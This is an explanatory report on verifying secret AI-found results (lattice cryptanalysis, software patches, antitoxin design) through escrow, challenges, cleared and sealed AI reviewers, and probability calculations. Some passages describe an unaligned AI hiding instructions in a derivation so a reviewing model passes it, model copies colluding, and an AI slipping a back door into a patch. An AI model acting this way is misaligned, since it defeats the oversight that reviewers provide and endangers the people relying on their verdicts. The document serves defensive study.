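Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published a different set of findings in full. The four papers are about lattices, the grids of points that the new post-quantum standards are based on. One describes an attack using a quantum computer, and the other three support the security of certain lattice systems. An internal Claude model found the results, and anyone can replay the proofs using the Lean files.

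Before publishing the papers, Anthropic showed them to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside cryptographers. The group released its own assessment on the day of publication. It found that the attack does not break the two main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but it expected the attack to improve and advised people to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the NCSC judged a practical attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer".

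Independent experts could also determine the result's limits. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, explains that the result does not improve the known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and does not weaken systems built on lattices without special structure. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but readers can check these points against the papers.

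| Question | Lattice papers | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Which cryptography do they affect? | Certain structured lattices | Elliptic curves, according to press reports |
| Does the attack need a quantum computer? | Yes | No, according to press reports |
| How much computing power would it take? | Far more than anyone will have | Unknown |
| Can outsiders check the mathematics? | Yes | No |

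The contrast shows how much more an outsider learns from a paper than from an official's assurance. The bank can ask its own consultant to check in the lattice papers whether the result covers the product it uses, but for the other weaknesses the consultant can only interpret official wording. The contrast isn't a fair test of secrecy, though. Anthropic could publish the lattice attack because nobody can carry it out.

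Open publication also lets readers find and raise unanswered questions, which a reviewer who can publish only "valid" cannot do. In October 2026 a team at Anthropic worked out how the US government had chosen the seeds, or starting values, for a set of standard elliptic curves in the 1990s. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator set by the clock, not from forgotten English sentences as people had believed. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing a separate program for the method. The program produced roughly twice as many valid seeds as the government had published, and nobody has explained why some were left out.

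### Botulinum "type H"

The botulism case shows what can happen when outsiders can't check a result. The California team's toxin came from bacteria in a sick infant, and the team called it type H because antitoxins against the seven known types, A to G, had failed to stop it. The gene sequence was withheld because that failure left no treatment.

That reasoning was circular, because the sequence was dangerous only if the claim about antitoxins was true, and withholding the sequence made that claim harder to check. Later work showed that the toxin was a hybrid. One part resembled type F, and the part that attaches to nerve cells resembled type A. An outside specialist with the sequence could have seen the resemblance to type A and immediately asked whether type A antitoxin had been properly tested. Type A antitoxin worked when other laboratories tried it, and most scientists now call the toxin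 type F/A or FA instead of H.

Until the correction in 2015, health officials had to plan for an untreatable poison that did not exist, and any work on a new treatment was wasted. A false claim like this can also encourage people who want to cause harm to look for an unstoppable toxin.

The secrecy was still reasonable given what the team believed, because publishing the sequence of a toxin that really had no treatment could have been disastrous. But the team would have done better to give the bacteria immediately to two or three qualified laboratories and ask them to repeat the antitoxin test, since the whole case for secrecy depended on its result. The laboratories would have needed to publish only whether the antitoxin worked.

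### Institutions that admit reviewers

American nuclear weapons laboratories have reviewed secret work for decades. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore have to use calculations and smaller experiments to judge whether the warheads would still work. Each assesses its own designs every year, and experts from the other laboratory also assess them, using their own computer programs. This is close to re-derivation, because the second laboratory starts from the same test data without assuming the first one's conclusions. The two are also long-standing rivals, so each has a reason to find the other's mistakes.

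Both laboratories work for the same department and rely on the same old test records, so an error in those records could mislead both. Few fields can afford two complete institutions. Sandia, the laboratory that engineers most of a warhead's non-nuclear parts, has no counterpart and mostly has to find reviewers among its own staff.

AI companies began giving outsiders deeper access in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models and commented on the passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. Such comments are useful because readers of the public version can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a reason for alarm. Someone who has read the passage can at least say whether it changes the conclusion.

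In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four *embedded assessors*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

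These assessors study AI models and how companies manage them, and neither company hired them to verify a secret attack on a cipher. But the same arrangement could be used for such a check if the assessors had the right expertise. The check's value would depend on what they could publish. A redaction can reverse a verdict, for example by removing "except for the last step" from "the derivation is sound except for the last step". The custodian and the assessors should therefore agree beforehand that the assessors will publish a one-sentence verdict that nobody may edit or delay. If no verdict appears by an agreed date, readers should treat the result as having failed the check.

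The comparison with bank examiners is only partly apt, because a bank can't tell its examiners to leave, while an AI company can usually decline to invite its assessors back. At the 1% annual rate per insider, six more insiders would also add about six percentage points to the yearly risk of a leak.

Governments may take over choosing the reviewers. According to Geo News, the NSA is considering one rule that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and another that would give the agency the first look at significant findings. The agency had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to leave any further research to a small team that works closely with it, according to a New York Times report cited in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said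 the government is right to decide "who sees what when".

Limiting review to a few cleared people reduces the risk of leaks, and a government can punish those who talk. But clearance rules tend to select reviewers of one nationality, with similar careers and often the same employer, which is how shared blind spots arise. One of Reuters's sources warned that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry figures and independent experts insist the controls would harm national security. The reviewer's own interests are also a problem. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and after Dual EC a bank has good reason to want a verdict from someone else too.

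### AI reviewers that read and are erased

Unlike a human reviewer, an AI model can be made to forget an attack, because reading a document does not change its weights and deleting its working memory removes everything it learned from the document. Several researchers have proposed using this. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) considers an inventor who can't sell an idea without describing it and fears that the buyer will then use it without paying. In the paper's proposal, AI agents inspect the idea, and the buyer learns nothing if there is no deal. The agents run inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted and can prove which program it is running.

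For the bank, the procedure might go like this:

1. The bank and the custodian agree on the reviewing model, its instructions and a time limit.
2. The custodian loads the committed derivation into a computer with no network connection.
3. The model tries to derive the result afresh, then reads the derivation and looks for errors.
4. After a fixed delay, the computer gives the bank one bit, pass or fail.
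5. The operators erase the computer's memory and destroy its drives.

Using ten such reviewers adds no insiders except the people who run the machine. The custodian already knows the derivation, so can safely receive a full list of objections. But a dishonest custodian could use that list to disguise a flaw and try again, so the bank should hear about every attempt.

*NDAI Agreements* presents an economic model and does not test whether AI agents judge ideas well. Other evidence is mixed. AI reviewers have found many real software flaws, which a program can confirm, but in *BadScientist* they accepted as many as 82% of fabricated papers. A sealed reviewer is therefore more trustworthy when it can test its conclusions by running something than when it can only read an argument.

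The reviewer may also share the author's flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. At that 60% rate, a reviewer that errs on half of the questions the author gets wrong will repeat the author's answer on about 30% of them. If it also reproduces 90% of the author's right answers, its agreement raises the probability that a result is right from 50% to 75%, compared with 98% for the fresh human team.

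Deceit makes this worse, because an unaligned AI could hide instructions in its derivation that tell the reviewer to pass it, and a copy of the same model might recognise the author and cooperate. The bank should choose a reviewer from a different developer, preferably an older model that people have studied for longer, even if it is less able. Another program can first rewrite the derivation in plain steps, which may remove hidden signals. The bank can also mix the real derivation with others that contain planted flaws, and ignore the verdict if the reviewer misses those flaws. This catches a careless reviewer more reliably than a treacherous one, which may recognise the real derivation among the decoys.

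The seal also needs checking. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, uses less than $1,000 of equipment to intercept the traffic between a processor and its memory and extract the keys that protect a trusted execution environment. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so guards and a locked room matter more than the processor's own protection.

Erasing the reviewer also destroys the evidence of how it reached its verdict. If the result later proves wrong, nobody can find out whether the reviewer was fooled, careless or disloyal, or which of its other verdicts to doubt. The custodian can keep the reviewer's notes in escrow, under the same split key as the derivation, but the notes are then another hazardous document to guard.

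## Choosing and combining checks

The bank can check a hidden derivation in many ways, but it can't use them all, because each takes money and time, and most reveal part of the derivation to someone new.

### The checks side by side

The ratings below describe how far a pass should raise confidence if people run the check properly.

| Check | Claims it suits | Must someone hold the derivation? | Against honest error | Against deceit | What leaks, and to whom | Cost |
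|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the wording | All | No | Strong, for mis-stated claims only | Strong, for mis-stated claims only | The claim, to its readers | Low |
| Commitment and escrow | Any written derivation | Yes | None alone | None alone, but prevents later changes | Everything, if enough key holders collude | Low |
| Challenges | "This can be done" | No | Strong | Strong, if the checker sets them | Timing and data needs, to the checker | Low, unless each run is expensive |
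| Random tests | Programs, drugs, materials | No | Strong for common failures | Weak | The result's behaviour, and perhaps its composition, to the tester | Low for software, high for drugs |
| Spot checks | Large data sets, long lists | Yes | Strong if many parts must be wrong | Weak against one planted flaw | The opened parts, to reviewers | Moderate |
| Proof checker in a sealed computer | Formal mathematics | Yes, at least an AI | Strong | Strong, unless the checker has a bug | One bit, to the checker | Moderate |
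| Zero-knowledge proof | Anything a program can check | Yes | Strong | Strong, unless the program has a bug | The statement and some size limits, to the proof's readers | High |
| Zero-knowledge proof with signed results | Claims that need a laboratory or expert | Yes | As good as the laboratory | As good as the laboratory | The tested object, to the laboratory | High |
| Debate | Long arguments that people can judge in steps | Yes, at least an AI | Moderate | Uncertain | Disputed steps, to the judge | Moderate |
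| Cleared reviewers read it | Any | Yes | Moderate | Weak | Everything, to the reviewers | High |
| Cleared reviewers re-derive it | Any they can solve | No | Strong if they succeed | Strong if they succeed | A second derivation, to the reviewers | Very high |
| Sealed AI reviewer | Any it can read | Yes | Moderate | Weak | One bit, to the checker | Low |

### When two passes add up

Suppose an AI reports that cipher B is secure. A program accepts a hidden formal proof, and a cleared reviewer reads the derivation and approves it. For illustration, each check passes 95% of right results and 5% of wrong ones, so each pass multiplies the odds by 19. If the checks fail independently, a bank that starts at even odds ends at

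1 × 19 × 19 = 361 to 1

or 99.7% confidence.

But both checks start from the same formal statement. Suppose that in 4% of the cases where B is insecure, the derivation is sound but the statement is wrong, perhaps because it counts an attack only if it recovers every key. Both checks then pass as often as they would for a right result. Each passes only 1.25% of the other wrong results, which keeps its overall error rate at 5%. The chance that a wrong result passes both is now

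0.04 × 0.95² + 0.96 × 0.0125² ≈ 0.036

A right result passes both about 90% of the time, so the two passes together multiply the odds by only 25.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Confidence, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 19 | 95% |
| Two passes that fail independently | 361 | 99.7% |
| Two passes that share the statement | 25 | 96.1% |
| Any number of passes that share the statement | at most 25 | at most 96.2% |
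| Two passes, plus a review that catches 80% of mis-statements | 122 | 99.2% |

The bank gains more from having one person review the statement than from a hundred more checks of the proof.

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem with the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B power station, and they combined two lines of argument to support one safety claim. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, work through a similar example with a statistical test and a mathematical proof. Each rests on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. The test alone gives 81% confidence and the proof alone gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if the assumptions fail independently. The same formula gives only 90% if the assumptions always fail together, which is no better than the proof alone.

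Passing a second check can even lower confidence in a result. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found cases of this in their model, though they don't say whether it happens with real experts. It could happen, for example, when a proof is surprisingly easy, which suggests that the statement being proved is too weak. If the people who wrote that statement also wrote the expected answers for the tests, the bank should then doubt the tests too.

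Using different AI models as reviewers helps less than one might hope. If one reviewer accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both accept 0.5% if their errors are independent but 5% if they overlap completely. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured this overlap in 15 models, using signals inside the models as well as their written answers. In one comparison, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. A more accurate reviewer would be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

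Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The bank asks both reviewers whether a step is valid, and separately whether it is invalid. If both reviewers say yes to both questions, they share an error. The method misses shared errors when each reviewer's two answers are consistent with each other but wrong.

Having an AI write the statement many times and choosing the most common version is also risky. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that wrote 30 versions of the statement for a simple programming task. Eight contained the same mistake and only five were correct, so the mistaken version won the vote. They instead have the model write the statement in two formal languages with different structures, and accept it only if a program proves the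 two versions equivalent. On two sets of programming tasks, this raised the share of accepted statements that were correct by 12% and 43% over the best alternative.

### How much confidence a decision needs

Suppose migrating to a new cipher three years early costs the bank an extra $30 million. If the attack on the old cipher is real and the bank keeps its original schedule, thieves will steal $300 million. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Waiting costs p × $300 million on average, while migrating costs $30 million either way, so the bank should migrate if

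p > 30 ÷ 300 = 10%

At 25% confidence, waiting costs an average of $75 million, so migrating is clearly better. At 5%, waiting costs $15 million and is the better choice.

Other responses need more or less confidence. Each row treats the action as the bank's only response.

| Action | Cost | Loss prevented if the attack is real | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the old and new ciphers together | $1 million | $200 million | 0.5% |
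| Migrate three years early | $30 million | $300 million | 10% |
| Stop electronic transfers until migration is complete | $240 million | $300 million | 80% |

People already act on weak evidence when acting is easy. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CoinDesk report that someone moved 50 bitcoin from each of four wallets to more secure address formats hours after the US government's warning in December 2026. The wallets had been untouched since the currency's first year. If the warning prompted the moves, the owner didn't need to know which algorithm was weak.

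The bank can use the same calculation to decide when to stop checking. Suppose it is 25% confident in the result and is considering asking cleared reviewers to re-derive the attack. At the illustrative rates used earlier, a failed attempt would lower its confidence to about 17%, still above the 10% threshold for migrating. The bank would migrate whether the reviewers succeeded or failed, so the check would spread the secret without affecting the decision.

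### A mathematical attack on a cipher

An AI company tells the bank that cipher A has an affordable attack, and the bank must decide whether to migrate to cipher B.

1. **Word the claim.** The bank asks whether anyone can recover a key for A for less than $10 million, the most it expects a thief to spend. It asks the same question about every cipher it might use, so that the AI can't direct attention to A alone.
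2. **Run A and B together.** This needs only 0.5% confidence, so it should not wait for the other checks. A thief must then break both ciphers. As Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out, upgrading next year won't recover traffic that someone records today.
3. **Put the derivation in escrow.** The custodian can't then change it to suit later questions.
4. **Set one challenge.** The custodian recovers a random key inside a sealed computer that also confirms the cost. If each run costs millions, one success is enough to show that the attack exists. It gives 95% confidence only that the attack works on at least 5% of keys, but that is reason enough to migrate.
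5. **Use reviewers if a full run is impossible.** A zero-knowledge proof can show that the attack works on a smaller version of the cipher. Cleared reviewers then judge whether the cost estimate holds for the full version.
6. **Decide on early migration.** Running both ciphers already prevents $200 million of the possible loss. Early migration prevents the remaining $100 million, so it now needs 30% confidence instead of 10%.

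The remaining doubt is mostly about B. If A is broken, the combination is only as strong as B, and the AI may know of a weakness in it. Years of failed public attempts to break B are better evidence of its strength than the AI's silence. The bank should also make sure that it can replace B later. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Hurst suggests asking vendors to show how they would change the algorithm that a device uses to verify its own software updates. If the change would require a new circuit board, the bank can still choose a different device.

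The bank can't set a challenge for the weaknesses announced in December 2026, but much of the migration was already planned. In October, NIST published *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the report disallows quantum-vulnerable public-key methods after 2035, with federal milestones in 2030 and 2031. If the bank migrates early and the warning proves exaggerated, it will have wasted only the extra cost of hurrying.

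That cost can still be large. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that a rushed migration costs far more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. NIST (2026) advises moving high-risk and critical systems first, with "both urgency and care". The last step, getting customers' devices to stop trusting the old root certificate, is slow. The bank can't skip it, because adding a new trusted root doesn't protect a device from forgeries made under the old one, as Hurst explains.

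### A patch whose flaw must stay secret

Suppose an AI finds a flaw in a bank's payment software and writes a patch. The patch itself will give attackers clues about the flaw, so the maintainers should do most of the checking before releasing it.

They first run the exploit against the current version on an isolated machine, which proves that the flaw exists. They run it again on the patched version, where it should fail. The patch may block only one way of reaching the flaw, so they also ask a different AI to attack the patched version. They then run ordinary tests to check that payments still work. Finally, two people who did not write the patch read every line, because a hostile AI could use an urgent fix to add a back door that no test would find. A patch is usually short enough to read in full instead of spot-checking.

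Anthropic followed a similar procedure for a Firefox flaw that Claude found. One researcher reproduced the flaw on a separate virtual machine, and two others confirmed it before the team reported it with a patch that Claude had written. By then Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, encouraged the team to send everything at once without validating each finding. Human checking may therefore become too slow to cover every bug, and maintainers should save it for the flaws that attackers could exploit.

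The bank receives the patch, a severity rating and an installation deadline. It doesn't need to know what the flaw is. If installing the patch costs $100,000 and an attack would cost $5 million, 2% confidence that the flaw exists is enough to justify installing it. The bank can install the patch on 1% of its servers, watch for failures, then continue or go back to the old version.

The main drawback is the volume of flaws to patch. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the 2025 total, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch those that Claude Mythos found. They also relay suspicions that hurried patching contributed to a run of outages that November.

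The remaining risk is a back door in the patch that both readers missed. Installing the patch gradually would not reveal it, because a back door does nothing until someone uses it. The bank can reduce this risk by limiting what the payment server can reach on its network.

### A medical countermeasure with a hazardous design route

An AI might design an antitoxin using reasoning that would also help someone alter the toxin to escape treatment. A health ministry can test the antitoxin without seeing that reasoning.

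1. **Separate the claims.** "It neutralises the toxin", "it is safe at this dose" and "it works on known variants" need different evidence.
2. **Put the design route in escrow.** The sealed record should include the candidates that the AI rejected, because reviewers will want to know why it chose this one.
3. **Have two laboratories test coded samples.** The samples include an existing antitoxin and a dummy, and the laboratories don't know which is which. They sign reports that cover every attempt. This comes early because it is cheap and catches the kind of mistake behind botulinum "type H".
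4. **Run a small safety trial.** Researchers can't ethically give volunteers the toxin, so evidence that the antitoxin works has to come from the laboratory and animals.
5. **Let cleared reviewers read the route.** They look for signs of delayed harm and for reasons to expect that a small change to the toxin would defeat the product.

The ministry must then decide who should receive it. Acting on a wrong result now does harm as well as wasting money, so the rule becomes

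confidence needed = harm if wrong ÷ (harm if wrong + benefit if right)

Suppose the toxin kills 60% of untreated patients. A working antitoxin reduces that to 10%, while a useless one raises it to 65% through side effects. The benefit is 50 percentage points and the harm is 5, so treating a dying patient is worthwhile if there is more than about a 9% chance that the antitoxin works.

For healthy children, the balance is reversed. If one child in a million will ever encounter the toxin, a working product saves about half a life per million children. A hidden, delayed effect that kills one child in 10,000 would kill 100 per million. The ministry would need to be 99.5% confident that the product works and has no such effect.

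Laboratory tests and short trials can't provide that confidence, however many are run, because they all miss delayed harm. The ministry can show the design route to more specialists, follow the first patients for years, or decide not to give the product to healthy people. It can still keep a stock for emergencies, where the remaining doubt is whether the toxin in an attack would match the one in the tests.

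### When checks disagree or run out of time

A concrete counterexample outweighs any number of approvals. If a test makes a program fail despite a proof that it never does, either the proof has a mistake or its statement doesn't match the program in use. The failure refutes the claim that the program is perfect, but a weaker claim may still hold. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that 4,603 clean runs give 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. After a single failure, about 6,635 successful runs support the same claim.

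Often one reviewer approves a result and another rejects it without giving a counterexample. With the 95% and 5% rates, an independent pass and failure cancel out exactly, so the bank is as confident in the result as it was before the reviews. It should ask the reviewers to identify the first step they disagree about, then have someone test that step. Adding a third reviewer and taking a majority vote is worse, because two of the three may share a blind spot.

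Everyone should agree beforehand on how to treat an unfinished check. If the laboratory's freezer breaks, the bank should ignore the check and use its earlier odds. If the custodian or the AI caused the delay, the bank should count the check as a failure, because otherwise anyone with a false claim could stall until the deadline. In either case, the bank can take the cheap, reversible step now and postpone the expensive one.

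### When someone else finds the secret

Once a rival has the derivation, secrecy no longer protects the bank from that rival. It may still protect the bank from everyone else, so the custodian needs to know how far the knowledge has spread. A cleared reviewer can compare a suspected copy with the escrowed document without confirming anything in public.

If criminals are already using an attack, defenders need enough detail to detect and block it, even if they have not finished patching. If only one careful laboratory has found it, the custodian can ask that laboratory to wait while defenders finish. If the derivation is public, withholding it mainly hinders defenders who obey the rules.

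A custodian should not wait for proof of rediscovery. If there is a 10% chance each quarter that someone else finds the attack, the chance that someone has found it after seven quarters is 52% (1 − 0.9^7). AI may make the real rate higher. In Schneier (2026), *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the programmer Simon Willison comments that rapid discovery appears incompatible with how open-source projects now keep flaws secret. A company's own model could also give the attack to the next customer who asks. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

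### Reviewing whether to keep withholding

The custodian should set an expiry date on the day it decides to withhold a derivation. The escrow holders can renew the secrecy, but only with written reasons, and it lapses if they do nothing. This schedule would suit the three cases:

| Secret | First review | Later reviews | What should end secrecy | What may stay closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | When the patch comes out, or after 30 days | Weekly | Most users have installed the patch, or attackers are using the flaw | The working exploit, for a few more weeks |
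| Attack on a cipher | After 90 days | Every 90 days | Important systems have migrated and old traffic has lost its value, or the attack is public | Steps that would help to break other ciphers |
| Route to a countermeasure | After six months | Yearly | The product also works on altered toxins, or the route is common knowledge | Steps that would help to design a new toxin |

Attacks on ciphers need extra care. Publishing one the day after everyone migrates would let anyone who had recorded old traffic read it.

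At each review, the holders should ask what harm the secrecy still prevents, who it harms, and whether releasing part of the derivation would be enough. Any sign of an attack, a leak or a similar publication should trigger a review within a day.

Software companies are already shortening their deadlines. Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would cut the wait before publishing details from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. According to Zorz's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), OpenAI's plan has five stages and lets a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

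A custodian can also end secrecy gradually. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes how Anthropic let its partners share findings with other firms' security teams, government agencies, software maintainers, journalists and the public. For a more dangerous secret, the custodian could share it with one of these groups at a time and check for misuse before including the next.

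Someone other than the custodian has to enforce the schedule. When VulnCheck found that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the old 90-day deadline unopened, another 168 were due to reach it within a month. The escrow holders should publish the date of each review and whether they renewed the secrecy, so that outsiders can see when a review is late.
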